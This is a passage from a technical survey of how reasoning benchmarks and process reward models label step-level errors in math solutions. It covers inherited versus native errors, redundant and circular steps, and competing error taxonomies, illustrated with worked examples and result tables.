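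On *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5's balanced accuracy for whole solutions was 89.7 in 2025, higher than that of all four newer models. This is weak evidence of a decline because the prompts again differed and the benchmark has so few error-free solutions. Each error-free solution accounts for 1.2 points of balanced accuracy, so changing the verdict on about three of them would close the gap between GPT-5 and Fable 5.1.

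## Separating new errors from inherited ones

A grader who keeps labelling after the first error soon reaches steps whose reasoning is correct but starts from a wrong value. In the greatest-common-factor solution, these are steps 15 and 16, which use the false factorisation of 200,000 as 2⁹·5⁴ from step 3. Step 3 contains a native error, meaning one the step itself introduces. Steps 15 and 16 contain inherited errors, since their reasoning is valid and their results are wrong only because they rely on step 3.

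Inherited errors seem to be common. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (Gao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to assign one of five causes to each wrong step in a sample of solutions. For both GSM8K and MATH problems, the most common cause was a mistake in an earlier step. However, the sample came from *Math-Shepherd*, which labels a step by whether continuations from it reach the right answer. Continuations tend to fail after an uncorrected mistake, so the next step can be labeled wrong even if it doesn't use that mistake. The count therefore probably includes some steps that didn't inherit an error.

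### Rules for steps that build on a mistake

*Hard2Verify* counts both new and inherited errors as wrong. Its instructions tell annotators not to apply "error carried forward" grading, the exam practice of giving marks for correct work based on an earlier wrong value. In their example, a solver incorrectly writes 1 + 1 = 3, then adds 5 to the result and gets 8. The second step is also incorrect because it builds on the first, even though its computation is right. The prompt for the models under test contains the same rule. *Hard2Verify* justifies the rule on the grounds that, in a mathematics competition, the entire solution must be correct to receive full points.

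That is a good reason to reject the solution, but it doesn't settle how to label each step. If inherited errors counted as correct, the native error would still make the solution wrong, and the first error would stay in the same place, since an inherited error always has a wrong step before it. The rule affects only the labels of steps after the first error. In *Hard2Verify*, annotators marked 780 steps incorrect in 158 flawed solutions. The first error in each solution must be native, but the labels don't show how many of the other 622 are.

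There are good reasons to credit valid work on a wrong value. If both steps of the example get the same label, the data don't show that the solver can add 5 correctly. The number of wrong steps also depends on where a slip falls. A slip in the first of ten steps that build on each other produces ten wrong steps, while the same slip in the last produces one. Training on such labels also penalises a model for the correct multiplication in step 16.

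Crediting these steps also has drawbacks. Step 16 gives the wrong greatest common factor, 320,000, so a "correct" label would mislead anyone who takes it to cover the result. A program that uses step labels to decide which partial solution to extend could continue one that is already wrong. An early mistake can also make the remaining work easier, for example by removing an awkward term, so the valid steps after it demonstrate less skill than the problem was meant to test.

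A separate label for inherited errors records both that a step's reasoning is valid and that it relies on an earlier mistake. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls such steps "accumulation errors".

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to advance the argument, and gives it the same error type as the original mistake. If a model falsely reports a dog bark and later chooses an answer because of it, both steps count as errors about what the recording contains. But a step that only restates the earlier error counts as correct. Treating the restatement as correct and a valid inference from the same error as wrong makes sense only if the labels are meant to show which steps push the solution towards a wrong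 answer.

A dataset builder can also avoid classifying the steps that follow an error. In an example from *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025), a model drops a pair of parentheses while simplifying a logical expression, then evaluates the altered expression correctly. The paper treats the correctness of such later steps as undefined and discards everything after the first error.

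The table applies these rules to the greatest-common-factor solution.

| Rule | Step 3 | Steps 4–14 | Step 15 | Step 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything after the first error is wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Discard everything after the first error | wrong | none | none | none |
| Native and inherited errors are wrong (*Hard2Verify*) | wrong | correct | wrong | wrong |
| Only native errors are wrong | wrong | correct | correct | correct |
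| Inherited errors have their own label (Mukherjee and colleagues) | native | correct | inherited | inherited |
| Inherited errors take the original type (*AudioProcessBench*) | wrong | correct | wrong, same type as step 3 | wrong, same type as step 3 |

### How premise-augmented reasoning chains work

To separate inherited errors from native ones, a grader has to know which earlier steps each step relies on. Mukherjee and colleagues record this in a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC), a solution in which every step has links to its premises. They define the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps with two properties:

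- **Verifiability:** a reader can check the step using these premises alone.
- **Minimality:** if any one of them is removed, the reader can no longer check it.

The problem statement counts as step 0, so it can be a premise too.

In the greatest-common-factor solution, the premises of step 15 are steps 3 and 13, which give the two factorisations. Steps 8 and 9 work out the powers of 2 and 5 in 20!, but they aren't premises of step 15 because step 13 already states those powers. Step 16 relies on step 15 for the powers and on step 14 for the rule for finding the greatest common factor from them. Step 3 isn't a premise of step 16 because step 15 already gives the numbers needed.

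The method has three stages.

1. **Find the premises.** A model reads the problem and the solution so far, then lists all the premises of the next step at once. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried asking about each earlier step separately. This takes many more queries, and the models often included steps that mattered only indirectly. On correct GSM8K solutions, the share of GPT-4o's chosen premises that were right fell from 89% to 75%, although it found 99% of the true premises instead of 94%. A missing premise does more harm than an extra one, because the step may then be impossible to check.
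2. **Look for native errors.** One prompt shows the model only the step and asks whether it contains a calculation error. Another shows the problem, the step and its premises, and asks whether the step follows. This second prompt tells the model to assume that the premises are correct.
3. **Trace inherited errors.** A program follows the links. If a step passed both checks but at least one of its premises is incorrect, the program labels it an accumulation error.

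Step 3 fails the calculation check. Steps 4 to 14 pass, and none of them has step 3 as a premise. Step 15 also passes, because 9 and 4 are the lowest powers in the two factorisations it uses. But one of those factorisations is wrong, so step 15 is an inherited error.

### Whether step 16 inherits the error

Step 16 is harder to classify. Its multiplication is correct, and it follows from steps 14 and 15. Step 14 is correct, and step 15's only error is inherited.

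The published algorithm labels a step as inherited if one of its premises "is incorrect", but it doesn't define "incorrect". If this means failing one of the two checks, step 15 is not incorrect, and step 16 would be labelled correct even though it gives the wrong final answer. This reading is especially damaging because the minimality condition removes the direct link from step 16 to step 3, so inheritance would stop after one link.

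Mukherjee and colleagues' definitions support the other reading. They call a step correct only if it has no error of its own and its premises are correct. Step 15 fails this definition, so step 16 does too. The algorithm also goes through the steps in order, so step 15 already has its error label when the algorithm reaches step 16.

A short definition removes the ambiguity. Let *N*ᵢ be true if step *i* fails one of its own checks, and let *D*ᵢ be true if the step depends on an error:

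*D*ᵢ is true if *N*ⱼ or *D*ⱼ is true for at least one premise *j* of step *i*.

A step is an inherited error in the PARC sense if *D*ᵢ is true and *N*ᵢ is false. In the example, *N*₃ makes *D*₁₅ true, and *D*₁₅ makes *D*₁₆ true.

Storing *N* and *D* separately also shows which steps have both problems. PARC's single label marks a step with both a miscalculation and a wrong premise only as native. ReasonDiag, a tool for inspecting reasoning traces presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), displays the two properties separately. A circle's fill shows whether the step itself is correct, and a red outline shows that the step depends on an error anywhere earlier in the chain. In one case study, a mathematics student started at the outlined final answer of a 97-step trace and followed the red links back to a subtraction in which the model failed to reduce a digit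 after borrowing from it.

### How well models find inherited errors

Mukherjee and colleagues tested PARC on their PERL dataset. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, wrote solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. The dataset has 203 solutions with right answers and 214 with wrong ones. To make another 190, GPT-4o inserted an error into a correct solution and adjusted the later steps to match.

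OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference labels for premises and errors. Two of the researchers checked 71 samples by hand and found problems with the error annotations in five. o1-preview labelled 2,134 steps as correct, 764 as native errors and 741 as inherited errors. Since the researchers chose the mix of right, wrong and altered solutions, these totals don't show how common either kind of error is in ordinary use.

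The boundary between the two kinds was also less clear than the definitions suggest. The prompt for o1-preview gives "using wrong intermediate results" as an example of an accumulation error, but it counts a step that uses a wrong value of a variable as a logical inconsistency, which is a native error. The second instruction was probably meant for values that a step miscopies, but read literally it also covers step 15.

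The table shows how often models gave steps the right label in GSM8K solutions with wrong answers.

| Model | Earlier steps shown | Correct steps | Native errors | Inherited errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | all | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o | premises it found | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | premises from o1-preview | 96.8% | 60.0% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | all | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
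| Llama 3.1 70B | premises it found | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | premises from o1-preview | 90.2% | 75.3% | 55.6% |

The two conditions labelled inherited errors differently, so the large gains on these errors don't show that models recognise them better when they see fewer steps. With all the earlier steps in view, the model had to choose the label itself, under instructions to focus only on whether the current step was valid. A model that followed these instructions would call a valid step correct even if it used a wrong value. In the PARC condition, a program derived the inherited errors from the links, so the model never had to identify them. A fairer comparison would have run the same program on the native errors that the model found with all the steps in view.

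The results for native errors are better evidence that showing the model only the premises helps. On these errors, the gain was about 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 14 for Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison is still imperfect because PARC uses separate prompts for calculation and logic, while the baseline uses one prompt for everything.

Tracing errors by program can spread the model's mistakes. If the model misses a native error, the program can't find the errors inherited from it, and if the model flags a correct step, every later step that depends on that step looks wrong too. False alarms became more common with PARC on some solutions. For MATH solutions with correct answers, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.6% to 91.8% when it saw only the premises it had found, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 90.6% to 51.0%.

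Long traces produce even more false alarms. ReasonDiag, by Chen and colleagues, combines PARC's method of finding premises with a fact-checking tool and a logic solver. On 13 DeltaBench traces that people had relabelled sentence by sentence, it found 80% of the wrong sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66%, and 43% of its flags were right. ReasonDiag raises so many false alarms partly because the solver rejects a step for any small leap or unstated assumption. Chen and colleagues accept this because they expect a person to review the flags, but a program that used the premise links to count errors would multiply the false alarms.

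### Root errors and their descendants

*FoE* ("Forest of Errors"; Jiang, Dong and colleagues, April 2026) applied a similar idea to reasoning models. A strong model first lists the errors in a trace. For each error, another model goes through the earlier ones, nearest first, and rates from 1 to 5 how likely each is to have caused it. The first earlier error to score at least 4 becomes the parent. An error with no parent is the root of a new tree.

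Reasoning models often reach an answer and then try the problem again in the same trace, so Jiang and colleagues analysed first and later solutions separately. The table gives averages for Qwen3-8B, with the first solution before the slash and later solutions after it. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Problems | Trees per solution | Errors per tree | Levels per tree |
|---|---|---|---|
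| AIME 2025 | 6.9 / 8.1 | 7.1 / 8.4 | 4.9 / 5.7 |
| MATH | 3.9 / 5.6 | 5.6 / 7.7 | 3.2 / 4.4 |
| GSM8K | 1.1 / 2.1 | 2.1 / 3.7 | 1.5 / 2.0 |
| GPQA | 4.2 / 6.1 | 5.1 / 7.6 | 3.4 / 4.9 |

Each tree has one root, so about one in seven errors in first solutions to AIME problems is a root, compared with about half for GSM8K. A grader would count about 49 errors in a first AIME solution, or 7 if counting only roots.

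These totals look high. The averages imply about 22 errors in a first solution to a MATH problem, yet the model answered 95.9% of those problems correctly. Either most of these errors were harmless or repaired, or the detection method flagged too many. Jiang and colleagues tested the links on 500 pairs of errors, and the scoring model agreed with human experts on 94% of them about whether one error was the parent of the other. The test did not check whether the errors themselves were real.

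Roots and descendants also don't correspond exactly to native and inherited errors. A descendant may contain a new mistake as well as a wrong value from its parent, so counting roots gives too few native errors. Because each error has only one parent, a step that multiplies two wrong numbers is linked to only one of them. PARC would link it to both, so a grader could see that fixing either number alone wouldn't make the product right.

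Jiang and colleagues also corrected errors while Qwen3-8B was still writing. When they corrected a descendant and left its parent alone, the parent led to at least one new error within the next 15 decoding steps in 84% of cases. They don't report the rate without any correction, so this doesn't show whether correcting the descendant helped.

In a second experiment, which did include a comparison, the researchers waited until a small tree had formed, then split the generation into two copies and corrected the root in only one. The finished trees in the corrected copy had 42% as many errors and 51% as many levels as those in the other. Some of the remaining errors may have been there before the split. This is good evidence that labeling the source of an error is useful for repairing a solution, however a grader treats the steps that inherit it.

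### When the error shows up late

Such a label helps only if the checker has found the right source. A checker can miss a plausible mistake and reject a later step where its consequences are obvious. In the greatest-common-factor solution, a checker that doesn't verify the factorisation in step 3 might accept every step before step 16, then reject that one because 320,000 is too large to divide 200,000. It would correctly report one native error but place it at step 16 instead of step 3.

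*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) proposes a method for separating new errors from inherited ones. A model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it provides a sound basis for the next step. Adding the second check can move the first flagged problem earlier, but never later. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the method divides that step and the next into smaller units and checks them again. Finally, a model uses the earliest remaining problem as a clue and compares possible sources across the whole trace.

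Its weakness is that it checks only the next step. Step 4 of the example doesn't use the false factorisation, so comparing it with step 3 would reveal nothing. Step 15 is the first to use the factorisation, so only the final search could trace the problem back to its source. A version that followed premise links could compare steps 3 and 15 directly.

### Errors that cancel and results derived again

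Two errors can cancel. Suppose a solver writes 7 × 8 = 54 and then 54 + 10 = 66. Both equations are false, but 66 is the correct value of 7 × 8 + 10. Both steps are native errors, although a grader who compares only the results with a reference solution would miss the second one. If the solver then divides 66 by 6 and gets 11, the division is valid and the result is correct. PARC would still label the step as inherited, and *Hard2Verify*'s annotators would have to mark it wrong, because both rules depend on what a step relies on, not on whether its result is true.

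A false premise can also lead to a true result without a second mistake. If step 3 had given 2⁶·5⁴, step 15 would have correctly found that the lowest shared powers are 6 and 4. This is still an accumulation error under PARC, but it isn't an inherited error under the definition at the start of this section, because nothing in the result is wrong. A dataset can support either definition if it separately records whether a step depends on an error and whether its result is true.

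Large steps can also make a new error look inherited. In the runners example from the section on reasoning traces, one step contains three correct speeds and a false ranking. If a later step uses only the speeds and makes an error, that error is new, but a link to the whole earlier step would make it look inherited. Smaller steps, or links to individual claims, would avoid this.

A later step can also derive a result again without using the wrong one. Suppose the solver of the greatest-common-factor problem had added, after step 14, that 200,000 = 2·10⁵ = 2⁶·5⁵, and had used this in step 15. The new factorisation relies only on the problem, so steps 15 and 16 would inherit nothing and the answer would be 40,000. Step 3 would still be a native error, but one with no descendants. (A step that explicitly withdraws an earlier error raises the questions covered in the section on traces.)

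If the solver instead repeats that 200,000 = 2⁹·5⁴, the error is inherited when the text refers back to step 3, but it is a second native error when new working contains the same slip. If the text gives no working, a grader can't tell which it is, and the simplest convention is to treat the repeated value as copied.

Finally, two earlier steps may reach the same correct fact, one through sound reasoning and the other through two errors that cancel out. A later step that uses this fact can be checked against either one, so it has two minimal sets of premises, and only one contains an error. PARC's definition doesn't determine which set to use. A reasonable rule is that a step inherits an error only if every minimal set of premises contains one. Under this rule, a step isn't marked as inheriting an error from a flawed derivation if the solution has also derived the same result correctly.

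## Deciding whether redundant, circular or irrelevant steps are errors

A step can be true, rely on no earlier mistake, and still add nothing to the solution. Graders disagree about whether such a step is an error, partly because they use the same words for different things.

### Four cases that look alike

Suppose a solver has to prove that the sum of two odd numbers is even. In a good proof, the solver writes the numbers as 2*a* + 1 and 2*b* + 1, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers, and adds them to get 2(*a* + *b* + 1), a multiple of 2. The first three lines in the table could appear as extra steps in this proof. The last line could be another solver's entire argument.

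| Case | Example | If a grader deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated true statement | "As shown above, the sum is 2(*a* + *b* + 1)" | the proof still works |
| True but irrelevant statement | "The product of the two numbers is odd" | the proof still works |
| Detour back to an earlier step | "2(*a* + *b* + 1) expands to 2*a* + 2*b* + 2, which factors as 2(*a* + *b* + 1)" | the proof still works |
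| Assuming the conclusion | "The sum is even, so it is 2*k* for some whole number *k*, so it is a multiple of 2" | no argument is left |

The repetition, the irrelevant remark and the detour at worst waste space, but assuming the conclusion is a real fault. The circular line opens by claiming what the solver has to prove, and nothing supports that claim. The line contains no false statement and each part follows from the one before, so a grader who checks only whether statements are true would accept it, while one who also checks what supports each statement would reject it as invalid.

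"Circular" can mean either a detour or an argument that assumes its conclusion. Logicians usually mean the second, but in *PRMBENCH*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) use "circular logic" for a detour, in which a solution goes from A to C, back to A, and then on to B. A dataset builder who gives both the same label will either mark harmless detours as errors or accept arguments that prove nothing.

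### What existing rules do with redundant steps

The annotation manual for *MR-GSM8K* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) counts an unnecessary or repetitive step as an error only if it directly causes one or prevents the solution from reaching its result. The benchmark has 2,999 solutions to grade-school problems and variations on them, and a model has to find the first error in each and explain it. In one sample solution, which the annotators marked correct, the model finds *X* = 4 in step 6 and then repeats the answer in steps 7, 8 and 9.

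Gao and colleagues included "useless step" among the five error reasons they gave GPT-4, but this doesn't make every useless step an error, because GPT-4 gave reasons only for steps already labelled "false". The labels came from *Math-Shepherd*, where a true step can be labelled "false" because it leads later attempts to go wrong. For such a step, "useless" may be the only reason on the list that fits. Treating the resulting counts as counts of mathematical mistakes will therefore overstate how many false statements the models made.

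PRMBench treats redundant steps and detours as faults that a PRM should detect. Song and colleagues accept that these steps don't make a solution incorrect, but argue that they waste computation and make the main idea harder to see. Their data gives redundant steps the same "error" label as false ones.

### ReasonEval's two scores

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, score correctness and usefulness separately. Their method, ReasonEval, counts a step as valid if it contains no mistake in calculation or logic, and as redundant if it is valid but doesn't help to solve the problem. A PRM trained on PRM800K estimates the probability *p* of each of the three labels for every step *i*. The scores are

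validityᵢ = *p*ᵢ(positive) + *p*ᵢ(neutral)

redundancyᵢ = *p*ᵢ(neutral).

A solution's validity is the minimum validity of its steps, and its redundancy is the maximum redundancy of its steps.

For example, a solution might have two steps. The first is the problem restatement from the section on labels, with probabilities of 0.20 for positive, 0.78 for neutral and 0.02 for negative, so its validity is 0.98 and its redundancy is 0.78. The second is a calculation with probabilities of 0.90, 0.04 and 0.06, in the same order. The whole solution then has a validity of 0.94 and a redundancy of 0.78.

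The maximum step score shows whether a solution contains a step that looks redundant, but not how many such steps there are. A twenty-step solution with one restatement can get the same score as one with fifteen. For all seven versions of ReasonEval, averaging the step scores identified redundant solutions slightly better than taking the maximum. Xia and colleagues suggest that averaging smooths out noise in the redundancy scores, but they kept the maximum, partly because they expect future models to be more accurate.

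A neutral label in PRM800K is also an imperfect sign of redundancy. Labellers could give it to slightly confusing steps, and they had to mark steps that were off-topic or went in circles as negative. ReasonEval may therefore learn to classify the most obviously redundant steps as invalid instead of redundant.

Xia and colleagues tested how well the method detects invalid steps on 159 solutions with correct answers, 83 of which contained an invalid step. For redundant steps, they used 300 PRM800K solutions, half of which contained such steps. They measured AUC, the chance that the method ranks a random faulty solution as worse than a random clean one, so guessing would score 50%. The seven versions of the method scored between 79.5% and 90.8% for invalid steps, but only between 62.7% and 65.6% for redundant ones.

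Versions built on models that were better at mathematics also tended to be better at spotting invalid steps, but not redundant ones. Xia and colleagues suggest this is because developers put correctness ahead of efficiency. Inconsistent labels may be another reason, since OpenAI's instructions often allowed the same step to be labeled either positive or neutral.

Xia and colleagues applied ReasonEval to solutions from open mathematics models and found that a higher score on final answers didn't guarantee better working. An older WizardMath model with 70 billion parameters solved 18.7% of MATH problems, while a newer one with 7 billion solved 31.0%. ReasonEval flagged an invalid step in almost the same share of their solutions with correct answers, 16.5% and 16.7%. The Abel models had high redundancy scores because they often began by restating the problem. Solutions with wrong answers also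 scored higher for redundancy than those with right ones, perhaps because uncertain models make more unproductive attempts.

The redundancy score was still useful for choosing training data. Removing solutions that scored above 0.15 from a set of 10,000 left 72% of them. A model trained on the remaining solutions solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 22.2% for one trained on the full set and 20.3% for one trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. The model trained on the filtered set wrote solutions about 6% shorter than those of the model trained on the full set.

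### How PRMBench makes its faulty solutions

Song and colleagues start with PRM800K solutions in which every step is correct. They give GPT-4o the problem, the solution and the definition of one kind of fault, and ask it to change or add steps so that the solution contains that fault. GPT-4o can also change the problem, and it returns the new solution, the numbers of the faulty steps and an explanation. A program then removes outputs with the wrong structure. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged more than 92% of the alterations reasonable.

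The benchmark has 6,216 solutions with 83,456 step labels. It covers eight kinds of fault, with about 750 solutions for each. Redundancy and detours are two of these, and the other six involve false, contradictory or unsupported steps. A ninth category has 165 solutions that are correct throughout.

An example in the instructions for GPT-4o shows a weakness of this method. The problem gives *x*² − *x* − 1 = 0 and asks for *x*³ − 2*x* + 1. The original solution spends its first four steps finding *x* with the quadratic formula, but never uses the result. It then replaces *x*² with *x* + 1 and simplifies the expression to 2. The altered version adds a step that verifies *x*² = *x* + 1 by solving the equation again, and only this step is listed as faulty. The four unused steps are at least as redundant, but they count as correct. If the test data contain similar cases, a model loses marks for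 flagging redundancy that was already in the original.

### How well models find redundant steps

PRMBench's score is the average of two ordinary F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for faulty steps. Random guessing scores 50. The last column of the table averages the scores for four categories of false or contradictory steps.

| Grader | Redundancy | Detours | Missing conditions | False or contradictory steps |
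|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 84.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.5 | 63.8 | 60.3 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 62.4 | 62.5 | 70.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 50.4 | 58.8 | 60.3 | 73.9 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 61.0 | 50.1 | 55.7 | 63.9 |
| Average of 14 PRMs | 50.5 | 52.9 | 54.4 | 60.0 |

Song and colleagues conclude that redundancy and detours are the hardest faults to find. This is true for the PRMs, but the four proprietary language models they tested did slightly worse on missing conditions, averaging 61.6, compared with 64.6 on redundancy and 62.0 on detours. The paper's summary scores hide this because they average the scores on missing conditions with those on fully correct solutions, where most models score above 90.

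The large Qwen PRM flagged only 5.4% of the faulty steps in the redundancy category, compared with 38.7% across the whole benchmark. But Zhang and colleagues built it to judge whether a step is correct, and a redundant step is correct. The low score shows that this PRM can't be used to find redundant steps, but not that it is bad at judging correctness. GPT-4o flagged 70.4% of the faulty steps in this category, but it also flagged a third of the correct ones.

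ReasonEval-7B, which has a separate redundancy score, was the best of the PRMs at finding redundancy. Its lead was much larger on a version of the benchmark for physics, chemistry and biology, where it scored between 69 and 75, while the large Qwen PRM scored between 42 and 45. In mathematics, ReasonEval-7B did no better than chance on detours. PRM800K's instructions may partly explain this, since a PRM that has learned to label circular steps negative will give them a low redundancy score.

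More recent results show a similar pattern. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano and o4-mini, and one "Flash" model each from Google and DeepSeek, on 600 PRMBench solutions. The models labelled 67% to 77% of steps correctly in solutions with redundancy or detours, and 70% to 84% in solutions with false or contradictory steps. All four are small or inexpensive, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

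Ling and colleagues treat redundancy as a flaw in how steps fit together, not in any single step. To improve a model's reasoning, they have it write five solutions to the same problem. A program then removes steps whose wording has little in common with the rest, which should catch irrelevant remarks, and merges identical steps, which should catch repetition. This filter could also remove a useful check that appears in only one solution.

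### Checks that find nothing

A check that confirms earlier work is the hardest case to classify. Deleting it doesn't harm the solution, so it fits the usual definition of redundancy. But the solver couldn't know beforehand that it would find no mistake.

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10% of its solutions, and a final check lets it catch and fix 80% of those mistakes. The check reduces the share of flawed solutions from 10% to 2%, but it finds nothing in 92% of solutions. If training penalised the model for checks that find nothing, the model would probably learn to stop checking.

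PRMBench is inconsistent about whether checks are faults. The added step in the quadratic example is a check, and PRMBench counts it as a fault. But one solution in the category without faults finds that a pencil costs 29 cents, then uses four more steps to confirm this with the two equations from the problem, and PRMBench counts all four as correct.

The difference between the two examples suggests that counting a check as useful if it tests the result in a new way is a workable rule. Putting 29 cents back into both equations does this, because the solver found the price by subtracting one equation from the other. Solving the same equation again by the same method is less useful, since a solver who made a mistake the first time may well repeat it, and a second identical check adds even less.

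### How much of a reasoning trace is redundant

Annotators judged 27% of DeltaBench sections not useful, and in Belkhiter and colleagues' tests, about two thirds of a trace came after the model could already give the right answer. These figures, from the section on reasoning traces, give a rough idea of how common redundant steps are, but neither measures it directly. The text after the first right answer, for example, includes checks that might have caught a mistake.

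Experiments that shorten traces provide indirect evidence about whether redundant steps are errors. *NeuReasoner* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained small detectors to monitor a model's internal activity for three problems: errors within a step, repeated switching between similar attempts, and too much reasoning about an easy question. When the system detects an error or repeated switching, it prompts the model to diagnose and correct itself. When it detects too much reasoning, it inserts a sentence saying that the thinking is finished. Across six models and five problem sets, this reduced tokens by 19.6% to 63.3%, while accuracy rose slightly. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B went from 1,573 tokens per problem to 588, and its accuracy from 94.1% to 94.6%.

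Most of the reduction in tokens seems to come from stopping early on easy questions. On MATH problems, a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model used 1,318 tokens with all three detectors, 1,434 without the detector for repeated switching, and 2,389 without the detector for easy questions, about as many as the original model used. So the models could do without much of their text on easy problems, but the experiment doesn't show how much of that text was repetition, irrelevant material or checking.

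A direct count of redundant steps would depend on how the grader defines them. Steps 10 to 12 of the greatest-common-factor solution work out the powers of 3, 7 and four larger primes in 20!, although none of these primes divides 200,000. A person would probably call these three of the sixteen steps redundant. A program that followed premise links would not call them redundant, because step 13 uses them to write the full factorisation of 20!, and step 15 relies on step 13. If step 15 had taken the powers of 2 and 5 directly from steps 8 and 9, the program would have found that the answer does not depend on steps 10 to 13. Under ReasonEval's definition, steps 1 and 2 would probably count as redundant too, since they only set up the task.

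### Choosing a rule

Zeng and colleagues' rule suits a dataset meant only to show whether solutions are correct. Under that rule, a solution that gives its answer four times is no less correct than one that gives it once. But correct padding lowers the step error rate without improving the mathematics. If a model adds ten correct restatements to a ten-step solution with one wrong step, the rate falls from 10% to 5%.

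Someone who pays for every token has good reason to count redundant steps as errors, as PRMBench does. But the "error" label then covers both false equations and harmless reminders. For teaching, the right rule depends on the reader. Xia and colleagues worry that redundant steps could mislead school students, but a beginner may need a restatement of the problem or a worked check.

A separate redundancy tag serves all these purposes better than either rule, because users of the data can include or ignore it. A repetition, an irrelevant remark or a detour would still be labeled "correct", and the tag would record which of them it is. Steps that check earlier work would need their own tag, so that users don't count them as redundant by default. A circular argument would be marked wrong at the step that first uses the conclusion without support.

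When two steps say the same thing, annotators should tag only the later one as redundant, since the first was new when the solver wrote it. A sensible approach that the solver tries and then abandons isn't redundant in the same way, because its failure became clear only later. Annotators can record it as an abandoned attempt.

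## Classifying the kind of error

After a grader marks a step wrong, a further label can record the kind of mistake. An error taxonomy is a fixed list of error types with rules for assigning them. The labels help developers decide what to fix, because a model that multiplies badly needs different training from one that misreads questions. But researchers define the types differently, so a "logical error" in one dataset may have a different label in another.

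### Six types on one problem

Suppose the problem is to find the largest area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 20. If one side is *x*, the other is 10 − *x*, and the area is *x*(10 − *x*) = 25 − (*x* − 5)². The squared term can't be negative, so the area is at most 25, and a 5-by-5 square reaches that maximum. Each row of the table gives a faulty step that a solver might write instead.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
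|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | An operation gives the wrong result | "At *x* = 5 the area is 5 × 5 = 20" |
| Invalid inference or logical gap | The conclusion doesn't follow from the reasons given | "A 3-by-7 rectangle has area 21 and a 4-by-6 one has area 24, so the largest area is 24" |
| Misread problem | The step contradicts or misquotes the question | "The two sides add up to 20, so the area is *x*(20 − *x*)" |
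| Misapplied theorem | The solver misstates a general result, or uses it where its conditions fail | "*x*(10 − *x*) is continuous for 0 < *x* < 10, so it has a maximum there by the extreme value theorem" |
| Invented fact or constraint | The step relies on something that is neither given nor true | "The length is twice the width, so the area is 200/9" |
| Missing case or justification | The step leaves out something the conclusion needs | "At *x* = 5 the area is 25, so the largest area is 25" |

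Two of these steps reach true conclusions, so a grader who looks only for false statements would accept them. One uses the extreme value theorem on an interval that doesn't include its endpoints, but the theorem guarantees a maximum only on an interval that does. The function does have a maximum, but the theorem doesn't prove it. *Hard2Verify* tells annotators to check both that a theorem's assumptions hold and that the solver has described and applied its consequence correctly. In the last row, 25 is the right answer, but the solver never shows that no other rectangle does better.

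### How five schemes divide the same ground

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave an early list of error types in *ROSCOE*, a set of automatic scores for step-by-step reasoning. They identified nine types by examining model errors in five datasets. The datasets weren't all mathematical, so the list includes errors of grammar and common sense. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng and colleagues gave annotators four types as a guide to what counts as an error. In PARC, their method of linking steps to premises, Mukherjee and colleagues divide native errors, the ones a step introduces itself, into two types.

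*SOCRATIC-PRMBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed of the five schemes, with 20 subtypes grouped by what the solver is doing: restating the problem ("transformation"), breaking it into parts ("decomposition"), collecting relevant facts ("regather"), deducing, verifying, or combining results ("integration"). *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) has the newest scheme, with five types for the errors planted in a test set called Trojan-Bench(H).

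The table shows where the six types above would fit in each scheme. The matches are approximate because most of the schemes define a type in only a line or two.

| Type | ROSCOE | *ProcessBench* | PARC | Socratic-PRMBench | Trojan-Bench(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation error | arithmetic | mathematical | mathematical error | conclusion counter-factuality | computational slip |
| Invalid inference | coherency | logical | logical inconsistency | conclusion invalidity, conclusion inconsistency, decomposition unsoundness, integration inconsistency, integration unsoundness | logical gap |
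| Misread problem | factuality | conceptual | logical inconsistency | transformation inconsistency | conceptual error |
| Misapplied theorem | no close match | mathematical or conceptual | either type | regather imprecision | misapplied theorem |
| Invented fact or constraint | hallucination | logical | logical inconsistency | premise unsoundness, transformation counter-factuality | logical gap |
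| Missing case or justification | missing step, commonsense | completeness | none for single steps | incompleteness in decomposition, regather, premise or integration | incomplete justification |
| Outside these six | grammar, redundancy, repetition | – | – | redundancy in decomposition, regather, premise or integration; detection error; correction error | – |

(Whether redundancy is an error at all is a question for the previous section.)

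Socratic-PRMBench has no separate type for calculation errors, and it can give the same false statement different subtypes depending on where it appears. If a solver wrongly says that a rectangle's sides add up to 20 while restating the problem, that is a transformation inconsistency. In a list of relevant facts, it would be a regather imprecision, and as the starting point of a deduction, an unsound premise. The subtypes show at what stage a solution went wrong, but anyone counting misread problems has to collect them from several subtypes.

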